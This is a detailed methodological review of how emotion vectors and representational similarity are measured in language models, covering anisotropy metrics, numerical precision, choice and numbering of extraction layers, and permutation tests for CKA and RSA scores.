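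| Meyer and Buys | Sentences in one language at a time | One token | 1,000 | All |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | Wikipedia articles | One token | 500,000 | All |

Measurements of anisotropy can differ even for the same layer of the same model. Ethayarajh (2019) reported a mean random cosine of almost 1 at the last layer of GPT-2, while Timkey and van Schijndel got 0.885 with different texts. By the formula, 0.885 corresponds to deviations 36% as long as the offset, so the activations still differ substantially.

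Jeong's anisotropy figure may also be narrower than its name suggests, because it may partly measure how alike full stops are. The paper quotes three of the twenty neutral sentences: "Today is Tuesday.", one about Paris and one about the speed of light. All three end in a full stop, and the extraction pipeline reads the last token of each text. If the other seventeen end the same way, and Jeong read all twenty at the last token, the figure compares twenty full stops. This is an inference from the paper's description, but Timkey and van Schijndel's results give it some support. In the older models they studied, the coordinates that dominate the cosine were particularly sensitive to full stops and to the opening position.

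The full stops cannot fully explain Gemma's 0.997, because Mistral 7B instruct scored 0.491 on the same sentences. They may not be a flaw in Jeong's comparison either. The emotion passages are prose and probably also end in full stops, and if so, the diagnostic describes the same kind of activation as the data. The full stops become a problem when a reader compares Jeong's 0.997 with Holmström and colleagues' 0.99 for Qwen3-8B, which comes from random tokens in ten languages. Measuring Gemma again at the last word of each sentence, and at random tokens in ordinary text, would show how much the full stops contribute.

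### IsoScore and the objection to mean cosine

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) argue in *IsoScore* that the mean random cosine does not measure isotropy at all. They define a set of vectors as isotropic if it has the same variance in every direction. Centring leaves those variances unchanged but brings the mean cosine to about zero, whatever the shape of the data. After centring, a thin line of points and a round ball both have a mean cosine of about zero, though the line is as anisotropic as data can be.

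Their alternative, IsoScore, starts from the variances along the principal components. It rescales them, measures how far they are from being equal, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The published algorithm has several steps, but they simplify to

k = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², and IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1)

Here k is roughly the number of directions the variance is spread across. If a model of width 9 has equal variance in three directions and none in the rest, k is 3 and the IsoScore is 2/8, or 0.25.

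IsoScore and the 98% count can give quite different impressions of the same data. If the data have ten directions, one with a variance of 100 and nine with a variance of 1, then k is 109²/10,009, or about 1.2, and the IsoScore is 0.02. Keeping 98% of the variance takes eight components, because the nine small directions together account for 8% of it. IsoScore mostly reflects the largest variances, while the 98% count also depends on the many small ones.

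Rudman and colleagues ran six tests of what a measure of isotropy should do. IsoScore passed all six, and the mean random cosine passed only the one for rotation. This counts less against the mean random cosine than it may seem, because they derived the tests from their own definition of isotropy, under which the offset is irrelevant. In a study that compares uncentred cosines, the offset can distort the result, and the mean random cosine is a reasonable way to measure it. The objection is mainly to calling this measure "anisotropy", so a paper can avoid it by labelling its figures "mean random cosine" and "components for 98% of variance".

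Meyer and Buys found that the two properties can also change separately. They trained their nine models further on ten African languages, in some runs with a penalty on high mean cosines. With the penalty, the last-layer mean cosine fell by between 0.18 and 0.69, depending on the model, while IsoScore changed by at most 0.011. A different penalty that raised IsoScore had little effect on the cosine. Meyer and Buys describe these side effects as negligible, but IsoScore is a fraction of the model's width, so a small change can involve many directions. In Gemma-3 1B, which is 1,152 wide, 0.011 amounts to about 13 directions, which could be a large change if the variance initially filled only a few dozen. Printing k itself would let readers see this.

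IsoScore also needs a large sample. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, showed that it comes out too low unless there are many more vectors than dimensions. For roughly bell-shaped data the size of the error follows a simple approximation:

1/k measured ≈ 1/k true + 1/n

Rudman and Eickhoff's test data had 768 dimensions and a true score of 0.86, so k was about 666. By this approximation, a sample of 700 vectors would give a k of about 341 and a score of 0.44. Their remedy, IsoScore*, blends the small sample's covariance matrix with one from a much larger sample. The bias hardly matters when the variance fills only a few directions. For example, with a true k of 20, a sample of 5,000 vectors gives a k of 19.9.

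### Why one number is not enough

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same mean cosine of 0.99, but the component count is 3,477 for OPT-6.7B and two for Qwen3-8B. Both models are 4,096 wide, so the difference does not come from their width. A similarity measure that gives extra weight to high-variance directions would draw on thousands of directions in OPT-6.7B and almost entirely on two in Qwen3-8B.

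The exact counts need care, partly because the software never keeps fewer than two components. Holmström and colleagues also chose the layers by different rules, taking the layer with the highest GMM dominance for Qwen3 and the one with the highest mean ILO for OPT, where GMM dominance was near zero throughout. The threshold matters for some models too. For example, BLOOM-560M needs 20 components for 98% of the variance but at most two for 90%. The contrast between OPT and Qwen3 holds despite these caveats, since at 90% the software still keeps 2,144 components for OPT and two for Qwen3.

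A handful of unusual tokens could produce a count as low as two. Suppose one token in thirty, such as the first of each sentence, lies far from all the others in a single direction. If its distance from the rest is about 40 times the typical deviation of an ordinary token, that direction holds 98% of the variance. The count would then depend almost entirely on the unusual tokens. It is a guess that this happens in Qwen3, but recomputing the count without each sentence's first token would be an easy way to check.

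Anisotropy sometimes comes from a single coordinate. The cosine of two activations u and v is the sum over coordinates of uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so a researcher can average each term over many pairs to measure how much it contributes to the mean cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, transformers from 2018 and 2019 with 768 coordinates each. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one coordinate contributed at least 99% of the mean cosine. At the last layer, the coordinate that contributed most had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to zero.

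A large but constant coordinate raises every cosine, while the differences between pairs come from the other coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the largest contributors to the cosines also drove those differences by removing them and recomputing the cosines. After they removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the originals. After they removed three from the last layer of GPT-2, the figure was 23%. Centring did not fix this in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the coordinates also had very high variance. But setting them to zero inside those two models barely changed the predictions, so the cosines largely reflected coordinates that the models made little use of.

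The exact shares from these old models will not carry over to current ones. But the calculation takes almost no compute, and the largest coordinate's share is worth reporting whenever the mean cosine is high.

### Rounding error and Gemma-3 1B

A high mean cosine could also come from numerical error. Jeong used the 16-bit number format fp16 and got invalid values (NaN, "not a number") in the deeper layers of Gemma-3 1B base. The paper suggests repeating the extraction in bf16, another 16-bit format, or in 32-bit fp32. The length formula helps to choose between them because it gives the size of the deviations that the format has to preserve.

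| Format | Largest rounding error per entry | The same error as a share of a 5.5% deviation | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 0.05% | 0.9% | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 0.4% | 7% | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| fp32 | 0.000006% | 0.0001% | about 3 × 10³⁸ |

If the offset and the deviations are spread evenly over the coordinates, rounding the activations once in fp16 disturbs the deviations by less than 1%, which is far too little to create a mean cosine of 0.997 or turn the emotion table into noise. In bf16 the disturbance could reach 7%. A rerun in bf16 would avoid fp16 overflow but round eight times more coarsely, so a changed result would be hard to interpret. A rerun in fp32 would be a cleaner check and needs little memory, since the weights of a model with a billion parameters take up about 4 gigabytes.

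This simple model leaves out several things, some of which make rounding more serious. The 5.5% describes differences between unrelated neutral sentences, and the differences between emotions may be much smaller. If they are a tenth as large, a single rounding could disturb them by up to 9% in fp16 and up to 71% in bf16, though averaging over passages would cancel part of that. Errors also accumulate. By layer 9 the model has added about twenty outputs to the residual stream, rounding each time, and later layers can amplify earlier errors.

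Suppose instead that one coordinate near 1,000 supplies the whole offset, and deviations with a total length of 55 are spread over Gemma's 1,152 coordinates, or about 1.6 each. In fp16, rounding changes the large coordinate by at most 0.25 and the others by very little. In bf16, it can change the large coordinate by 2, which is more than that coordinate's typical deviation, but the other 1,151 still change little. Rounding would then do little damage overall, and the mean cosine of 0.997 would be a real property of the model, caused by one coordinate.

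Overflow is the most likely source of the invalid values. A result above 65,504 becomes infinity in fp16, and subtracting or dividing infinities gives NaN. Squaring any entry above 256 causes overflow unless the software switches to a wider format for that step. If Gemma's activations grow steadily with depth, some coordinates at layer 9 could be in the tens of thousands, where neighbouring fp16 numbers are 8 to 32 units apart.

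An fp32 run on the same passages and at the same layer would separate these possibilities. It should also record the largest coordinate's share of the mean cosine. Repeating the run on different hardware would help too, because Jeong ran the smaller models on Apple's graphics backend and the two largest families on Nvidia cards. If the emotion table from the fp32 run still correlates with the other models at only about 0.2, 16-bit arithmetic is not the reason for Gemma's low scores.

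## Recording the extraction layer and the other extraction choices

To reproduce a set of emotion vectors, another team needs to know the extraction procedure as well as the model. Jeong applied several extraction procedures to the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared the resulting emotion tables. On Mistral, two procedures gave tables that correlate at only 0.09. Changing the model made less difference in these tests. When every model went through the same procedure, Mistral's table correlated at 0.74 or more with those of the four other non-Gemma families.

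### Two ways to extract an emotion vector

The main results in Jeong's study come from a procedure in which the model reads prewritten passages. In the other procedure, the model writes stories about each emotion. That one comes from an earlier paper, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), and adapts the method that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The two procedures differ in every row of this table, and a methods section should state each of these choices:

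| Choice | Passage procedure | Story procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Prewritten passages | Stories the model writes |
| Chat template | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Token position | Last token of the passage | Middle of the story |
| Layer | Lowest mean cosine among the emotion vectors | Middle of the network |
| Centring baseline | Mean of the 21 emotions | Mean of ten neutral stories |
| Decoding | None, since the model only reads | Most probable token at each step, up to 256 tokens |
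| Precision | fp16 | fp16 or INT8 |

The chat template is the set of markers that an instruct model's input format requires around a user's message. With a template, the last token may be a marker that is the same for every text, so a paper that gives the token position as "last token" should also report whether it used a template.

The centring baseline matters because emotional stories share features that neutral stories lack. Subtracting the neutral mean leaves this shared component in every emotion vector and raises all the cosines between them, while subtracting the mean of the emotions removes it.

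Decoding settings affect how many distinct stories a dataset contains. A model that always picks the most probable token writes the same story each time it gets the same prompt. Jeong lists five prompt templates with ten generations each, or 50 stories per emotion. Unless the prompts varied in some other way, only five of those 50 stories are distinct. A methods section should therefore give the number of distinct stories.

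The report should also record the exact model version. Jeong first extracted vectors from version 0.1 of Mistral's base model and version 0.3 of its instruct model, and later extracted the base model's vectors again so that the versions matched.

### How much the choices change the emotion table

Jeong compared the procedures in four ways. Each figure is the rank correlation between two emotion tables from the same model. INT8 is an 8-bit number format that saves memory by rounding a model's weights more coarsely than fp16 does.

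| Tables compared | Difference of interest | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages and stories, both in fp16 | Method | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Stories with two sets of settings | Implementation details | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Stories in fp16 and in INT8 | Precision | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Passages in fp16 and stories in INT8 | All of these mixed | 0.409 | 0.325 |

Agreement was lowest when implementation details differed. Two runs gave almost unrelated tables, even though a paper could describe both as "generation-based extraction in fp16". The runs differed in eight settings, including the number of prompts, decoding, token position, layer, template and centring baseline. Nobody has yet varied these settings one at a time, so it is unknown which matter most.

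The paper defines condition B, one of the runs behind these figures, in two incompatible ways. The text describes B as an INT8 run identical to condition D, the INT8 stories in the table. The rows for implementation details and precision would then compare the same two tables, so they could not have different values (0.019 and 0.215). The figure caption describes B as an fp16 run, which fits the numbers better, but it also lists the earlier paper's settings for B, and the other fp16 run already used those. B is most likely an fp16 run with the alternative settings listed in the text.

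The comparison of methods is also confounded. Besides switching from passages to stories, it changes the layer, the token position and the centring baseline, and probably the chat template. Any of these changes could explain part of the disagreement.

The precision figures reflect both rounding and differences in the text from which activations are extracted. An INT8 model can choose a different word early in a story, and everything after that word may then differ. Running both formats on the same prewritten passages would isolate the effect of rounding.

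A reader who took the mixed figure for the effect of precision would underestimate the disagreement in Mistral and overestimate it in Llama. A higher correlation means less disagreement, so Mistral's mixed figure of 0.409 makes precision look less harmful than 0.215 does, and Llama's 0.325 makes it look more harmful than 0.527 does. The text reverses the two errors, though the paper's introduction correctly refers to overestimating Mistral's similarity.

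For Mistral, the passages agree with the INT8 stories at 0.409, but neither agrees well with the fp16 stories (0.091 and 0.215). Noise in the table from the fp16 stories could explain much of this pattern, because those stories appear in all three of the low comparisons. Jeong doesn't report that table's reliability, which could be estimated by splitting the stories for each emotion into two halves and correlating the two resulting tables.

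### Layer numbers and software versions

Even a stated layer number can be ambiguous. TransformerLens, a library for reading activations inside a model, numbers the layers from 0. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many researchers use to load open models, returns the activations as a list named hidden_states. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the list holds the output of each layer plus the initial embedding output, the token's vector before any layer has changed it. The embedding comes first and takes position 0, which moves every layer up by one:

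| Activation after | TransformerLens | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding | hook_embed | hidden_states[0] |
| The first layer | blocks.0.hook_resid_post | hidden_states[1] |
| The twelfth layer | blocks.11.hook_resid_post | hidden_states[12] |

"Layer 12" can mean the twelfth layer or the thirteenth, depending on whether the count starts at 1 or 0. Jeong's two papers probably number the same layer of SmolLM2 instruct differently. The earlier paper found the best separation at "layer 12", or 50% depth, and the later one chose "layer 11", or 45.8%. Both give the model an anisotropy of 0.808. The earlier paper also reports a layer 24 for this 24-layer model, which does not exist if the count starts at 0.

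Relative depth has the same problem, because the later paper divides the zero-based index by the number of layers. For Gemma-3 1B instruct, this puts layer 15 of 26 at 57.7%, although 16 layers have run by then, which would be 61.5%. Giving the exact hook name or list position avoids the ambiguity.

Jeong used TransformerLens for eight models and Hugging Face for the other four. To test whether the two libraries give the same vectors, Jeong ran Llama 3.2 3B instruct through both and compared the 21 emotion vectors at layer 11 (TransformerLens numbering). The mean cosine between matching vectors was 0.999998, and the two emotion tables had a rank correlation of 0.99999. The choice of library made no practical difference for this model and layer.

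The test covers only that one model and layer. Jeong expects the result to generalise because the residual stream at a given point is the same whichever library reads it. But Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, notes that TransformerLens reimplements each architecture and may introduce subtle differences from the original. The match also fails at the last layer of Llama models, where Hugging Face's list holds the activation after the final normalisation and TransformerLens's hook holds it before. Jeong's comparison does not include any last layers. A test on Mistral would have been more relevant, since Mistral is one of the two families that needed Hugging Face. TransformerLens supported Mistral version 0.1, though not version 0.3.

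Software versions matter because an update can change what the same code extracts. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, the layers of Qwen and Llama models return a tensor (an array of numbers) where they used to return a tuple containing one. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that took the first element of the tuple could now take the first text of a batch and discard the rest without an error message. Dumas's library, nnterp, tests each model as it loads, for example by checking that outputs have the expected shape.

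### Rules for choosing a layer

The simplest rule is to use the same relative depth in every model, so that researchers cannot pick a layer because it gives the result they want. Jeong's earlier paper always used the middle layer, based on a sweep of four layers in SmolLM2. The mean cosine between emotion vectors was 0.960 at layer 6, 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24. This is weak evidence for a general rule, since it covers only one model and the values at layers 12 and 18 are close. A fixed depth may also miss the relevant layers in some models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that emotion representations are localised in specific regions of a model.

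Another option is to train a probe at each layer and pick the layer with the most accurate probe. This works only if accuracy varies across layers. In the multilingual study by Holmström and colleagues, the language probes were almost perfect at every layer, so accuracy would have been a poor way to choose a layer.

A related rule picks the layer where two groups of activations separate most clearly. Steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, provides an independent test of this rule. Its effect depends heavily on the layer. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, compared several rules on five models and six persona tasks, such as making a model's answers more conscientious. When they steered at a single layer, the most separable layer did worse than a random one in three of the five models, though by only 0.3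 percentage points in two of them. In the third, Qwen 2.5 3B, the probability of the desired answer was 61.1% with the most separable layer, 63.9% with a random layer and 64.3% without steering.

Different rules can also pick very different layers. For conscientiousness in the same Qwen model, a rule that combines separability with the consistency of the examples picked layers 21 to 23, and the probability of the desired answer was 51.6%. A version of Nguyen and colleagues' rule, which favours layers where the differences between paired examples vary widely, picked layers 33 to 35, and the probability was 84.9%.

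Separability is still useful for other purposes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that it reliably predicts how well steering works across 36 datasets. But that result compares behaviours, and choosing a layer requires comparing layers for the same behaviour.

Researchers can also choose a layer by comparing results across layers. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes steering at every layer and keeping the one with the most balanced effect in both directions. This is a good rule for a steering study, but the best layer for changing a model's output may not be the best for comparing its representations with another model's.

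When comparing models, some researchers might instead choose the pair of layers that match best. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, which gives 896 pairs, and chance will inflate the highest of the 896 scores. This method could also select a different layer of one model for each model it is compared with, so its scores would come from different sets of vectors.

### Why the lowest mean cosine does not measure separation

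Jeong's main study uses the layer where the mean cosine between the 21 centred emotion vectors is lowest, on the grounds that the emotions are furthest apart there. A short calculation shows that this does not follow. The earlier shortcut for mean cosines scales the vectors to length 1 and uses s, the squared length of their average. For 21 vectors,

mean cosine = (21s − 1) / 20

Since s cannot be negative, the mean cosine cannot be lower than −1/20, or −0.05. Centring makes the 21 vectors sum to zero. If they all have the same length, they still sum to zero after scaling, so s is 0 and the mean cosine is exactly −1/20 however the emotions are arranged.

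With four vectors the lowest possible value is −1/3, and a small example shows the problem:

| Layer | Centred vectors for four emotions | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (−1, 0) | −0.333 |
| Q | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | −0.333 |
| R | (3, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) | −0.167 |

At layer P, two pairs of emotions have identical vectors, yet P ties with Q, where the emotions are evenly spread. All four emotions have different directions at layer R, but the rule prefers P because the vectors at R have unequal lengths. In effect, the rule rewards equal lengths and not separation. (Vectors of unequal length can also reach the minimum if their directions happen to balance, as two long opposed vectors and two short opposed ones do.)

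The mean cosine also changes very little even when the vectors differ quite a lot in length. Suppose the last vector is about six times as long as the other 20, which are equally long and evenly spread except for a slight shared tilt away from it. The mean cosine is then about 0.00, compared with −0.05 if all the vectors were equally long. The minimum over layers may therefore depend on very small differences in mean cosine.

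The sweep in the earlier paper could range from 0.357 to 0.960 because the story procedure subtracts a neutral baseline, so those vectors need not sum to zero. That range mostly reflects the size of the component all the emotions share, and subtracting the emotions' own mean would remove that component.

The similarity scores from the main study can still be sound. The emotion tables of five families agree closely at the chosen layers, which would be unlikely if those layers held little information about emotion. Conclusions about layer depth are weaker. The chosen depths range from 34.6% to 57.7% in the paper's table, though the lower end is 25% in the text. Jeong interprets the depth as a signature of each model family, partly because the base and instruct versions usually share a layer, but similar vector lengths within a family could produce the same pattern.

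The rule also affects the puzzling case of Gemma-3 1B. The base model's deeper layers had invalid values, so the search was limited to roughly the first twelve of its 26 layers, and it selected layer 9. For the instruct version, it selected layer 15, which was unavailable for the base model. The similarity of 0.19 between the two versions was therefore measured at different depths. Comparing both versions at layer 9 would show how much of the gap comes from depth.

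A better measure of separation would divide the typical distance between emotions by the typical distance between passages about the same emotion. Jeong used several passages per emotion, so the data for this already exist.

### How much results can change between layers

Neighbouring layers can give very different results. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well interpretability methods could uncover hidden quirks trained into small language models, such as bringing up submarines in any military context. Each model had several versions, trained with different methods and adjusted to show the quirk about equally often.

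One of these methods, the logit lens, shows which words an activation would favour if it came from the model's last layer. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the difference between each trained model's activations and the original model's, then added up the probabilities of words related to the quirk. Among five versions of the submarine model, the one trained only on example conversations showing the quirk had the lowest score at layer 14 (0.003) and the highest at layer 15 (0.687), the last two of the model's 16 layers, which are numbered from 0. An off-by-one error in the layer number would therefore have reversed its rank.

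The ranking of the methods also depends on the layer. At layer 7, the logit lens generally stayed at or below the level expected from noise, even for quirks it detected at later layers. Steering worked considerably better at layer 7 than at later layers for models with a preference for Italian food, but the opposite was true for the submarine models. A study limited to the middle layer would therefore rate steering and the logit lens differently from one limited to the last layers. The main results use each model's best layer, which hides this variation.

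These scores measure how easily a method finds a quirk, and they may change more between layers than similarity scores do. The logit lens in particular depends on how close a layer is to the output. Jeong's paper reports emotion similarities only at the chosen layers, so it is still unknown how much they change with the layer.

### When one layer is enough

Reporting results from a single layer is enough if the researcher fixed that layer before seeing any similarity scores and the conclusion concerns only that layer. For example, a study of why steering works at layer 14 of one model needs the vectors from layer 14. Choosing the layer using separate data is also acceptable. Even then, the scores at the layers just before and after it are worth checking, because a result that disappears one layer away needs an explanation.

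A profile over all layers is necessary when the claim is about whole models, when the researcher chose the layer using the same data, or when the models being compared have different depths. It is especially useful for checking whether a low score is due to the choice of layer. For example, if Gemma-3 1B base scores about 0.2 against other models at layer 9, the choice of layer explains the low score if the score rises to 0.7 at layer 6, but not if it stays near 0.2 at every usable layer. The profile should show similarity at matching relative depths, along with each model's anisotropy at the same layers.

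This takes little extra computation, because a model computes every layer on the way to its output. For Llama 3.1 8B, 21 emotion vectors at all 32 layers come to about 2.8 million numbers, or 5.5 megabytes in fp16. Jeong has released the emotion vectors for every layer, so anyone could compute these profiles without rerunning the models, except for the deeper layers of Gemma-3 1B base.

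## Testing a similarity score against chance and against the search over layers

Chance alone can give two unrelated models a similarity score of 0.01 or 0.8, depending on the measure and the number of items, and picking the best-matching layers raises the score further. Gröger and colleagues propose comparing each score with the scores that the same two models get after a random shuffle of the items.

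### What chance produces

CKA has a high chance level because its numerator is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY. Each entry measures how one coordinate of the first model varies with one coordinate of the second. Between unrelated models these entries are small and random, but squaring makes them all positive, so they cannot cancel. Wider models have more entries to add up, and Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level grows with the width d divided by the number of items n.

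If both models have width d and equal variance in every direction, the chance level is about d/(n + d). The table also covers two models that share half of their variance in every direction, for which CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited data:

| Width divided by items | CKA of unrelated models | CKA when the true value is 0.25 | The same after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
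| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The corrected score is (score − chance) / (1 − chance). Without this correction, a reader would think the models in the last row are nearly identical.

Real activations have unequal variances, which lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its exact value, averaged over all possible shuffles:

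chance CKA = √(P_A P_B) / (n − 1)

Here P is each model's value of k from the IsoScore formula, computed on the same items. It is roughly the number of directions the model's variance fills. With 1,024 items, the chance level is 0.02 if P is 20 in both models and 0.49 if P is 500. With only 21 emotions, a P of 10 gives a chance level of 0.5. If a paper reports P, readers can work out the chance level of its CKA scores.

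The chance level for the overlap of k nearest neighbours among n items is k/(n − 1), because after a shuffle each of the other n − 1 items is equally likely to appear in a neighbour list. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of the models' widths.

RSA scores are correlations, so they average zero over all shuffles. Scores from individual shuffles still vary around zero, and can vary widely when there are few items.

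### What searching over layers adds

Many studies report the highest similarity score over all pairs of layers, and this score tends to be inflated by chance because it is picked from many. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four would be about 1.0 standard deviation above the average. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B have 896 layer pairs, and the highest of 896 scores would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their scores are not independent.

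Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over M pairs is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), even when the scores are related. Here μ is the mean of the chance scores, σ describes how widely they scatter around it, and C is a constant. The increase with M is slow, but it favours deeper models, which are often wider too. In simulations with random activations, the highest CKA was clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two, although no layers had anything in common.

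### The permutation test

The procedure works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score for the real pairing of items, s. If the study reports the highest score over layer pairs, compute all the pairs and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the items of the second model and leave the first model alone. Use the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Compute the score again exactly as in step 1, including any search over layers.
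4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, B times in all. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
5. Sort the real score and the B shuffled scores together from lowest to highest. The critical value τ is the entry at position (1 − α)(B + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false positives. With 200 shuffles and an α of 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
6. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (B + 1).
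7. The calibrated score is (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), or zero if that is negative. Here s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1.

Suppose two models have two layers each, which makes four layer pairs. To keep the example short, it uses only four shuffles and an α of 0.2:

| Pairing | Layers 1 and 1 | Layers 1 and 2 | Layers 2 and 1 | Layers 2 and 2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
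| Shuffle 1 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the researcher chose layers 2 and 2 in advance, only the column for that pair matters. The critical value is the fourth of its five scores in ascending order, 0.45. The p-value is 1/5, and the calibrated score is (0.52 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or 0.13. If the researcher found this pair by searching, the real score is compared with the numbers in the last column instead. The critical value is then 0.52, the p-value is 2/5, and the calibrated score is zero.

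The shuffled runs must repeat the search because testing each layer pair separately and reporting the best one gives every pair its own chance of a false positive. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, scores calibrated pair by pair still rose with the number of layers.

The shuffle has to be the same at every layer because a model's layers all process the same items. If a wrong pairing happens to match well at one layer, it will probably match well at the next layer too. Separate shuffles would make the 896 scores nearly independent, so their maximum would usually be too high and the test would miss real similarity.

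The test takes little compute for most measures. Shuffling doesn't change the relations between items within a model, so the software computes each model's table of relations once and only relabels it for each shuffle. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA, or about 18 seconds for 896 pairs.

### A trend that partly disappeared

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models scored higher on similarity to vision models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with captions. For each pair they took the highest score over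 layers, and then correlated the scores with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA leaves out each item's comparison with itself, which brings its chance level to zero.

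Calibration weakened the evidence that CKA similarities grow with capability, but it didn't show that the similarities were spurious, because all 204 pairs scored above chance at the 5% level on both CKA and nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

The CKA half of this conclusion is less secure. A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models. The result for unbiased CKA is also puzzling. A formula in Shi and colleagues gives its shuffled scores for 1,024 items a standard deviation of only 0.0014 at any one layer pair. The critical value should therefore be small, and subtracting it should barely affect the trend unless the real scores are also close to zero.

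Shi and colleagues also object to calibrating a maximum over layers. The highest shuffled score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best in the real data. Suppose a small model's best CKA with some vision model is 0.30 and the chance level is 0.05 at every layer. If the critical value is the highest chance level across layers, the calibrated score is 0.25/0.95, or 0.26. A larger model scores 0.40 at a layer where chance is also 0.05, but chance is 0.25 at another layer. Its calibrated score is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20, so it ranks below the small model because of a layer that didn't produce its best match.

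For the LLaMA-1 models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign when they fixed the layer at the middle or the end of the network. They consider global convergence an open question.

The p-value is still valid for testing whether two models match at any layer. The problem arises when a study compares the calibrated maxima of different models. Nearest-neighbour overlap mostly avoids this problem because its chance level is the same at every layer. For CKA, a study can fix the layers in advance or use the unbiased version. Fixing the layers ensures that the subtracted value belongs to the layers that produced the score, although the chance level at those layers can still grow with model size.

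### Testing correlations between RDMs

The usual formula for the p-value of a correlation assumes independent observations. The 210 entries of an emotion table are not independent, because each of the 21 emotion vectors contributes to 20 of them. Noise in the vector for "sad", for example, affects all 20 of its entries.

For this reason, Jeong declines to give a p-value in the text when comparing Qwen 2.5 with Llama 3.2, whose tables correlate at 0.81. But the figure title for the same comparison gives p = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹, which is about what the usual formula gives for 210 independent observations. This cannot be a correct permutation p-value. There are 21!, or about 5 × 10¹⁹, ways to reassign the emotion labels, so even a test that tried them all could not give a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

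The correct test shuffles one model's emotion labels, which moves whole rows and columns of its table together. Shuffling the 210 entries individually would give tables that no set of vectors could produce. For example, if "happy" has a cosine of 0.95 with both "grateful" and "hopeful", then the cosine between "grateful" and "hopeful" must be at least 0.80, but shuffling individual entries could make it −0.5.

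The amount of scatter under label shuffling depends on whether some emotions have higher cosines than others across the board. Let a be the share of the variance in a table that comes from such overall differences between emotions. For a Pearson correlation between the tables of models A and B, the variance over all possible shuffles is

a_A a_B / (n − 1) + 2(1 − a_A)(1 − a_B) / (n(n − 3))

The same formula applies to Spearman correlation if the tables hold ranks. For 21 emotions, the standard deviation is 0.07 if a is 0 in both tables, 0.12 if it is 0.5, and 0.22 if it is 1. The usual formula always gives about 0.07, so it can greatly overstate significance.

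For Jeong's main tables, the standard deviation of shuffled scores is probably near the low end of the range. With centred vectors of equal length, every emotion's cosines with the other 20 average exactly −0.05, so no emotion is more similar to the rest on average. If the standard deviation is about 0.07, roughly 5% of shuffled scores exceed 0.12, and the correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 among the five families are far beyond chance. The scores of Gemma-3 1B base, 0.17 to 0.25, are probably above chance too, but this would not be clear if the standard deviation were 0.12. Running the test on Jeong's released tables would take seconds.

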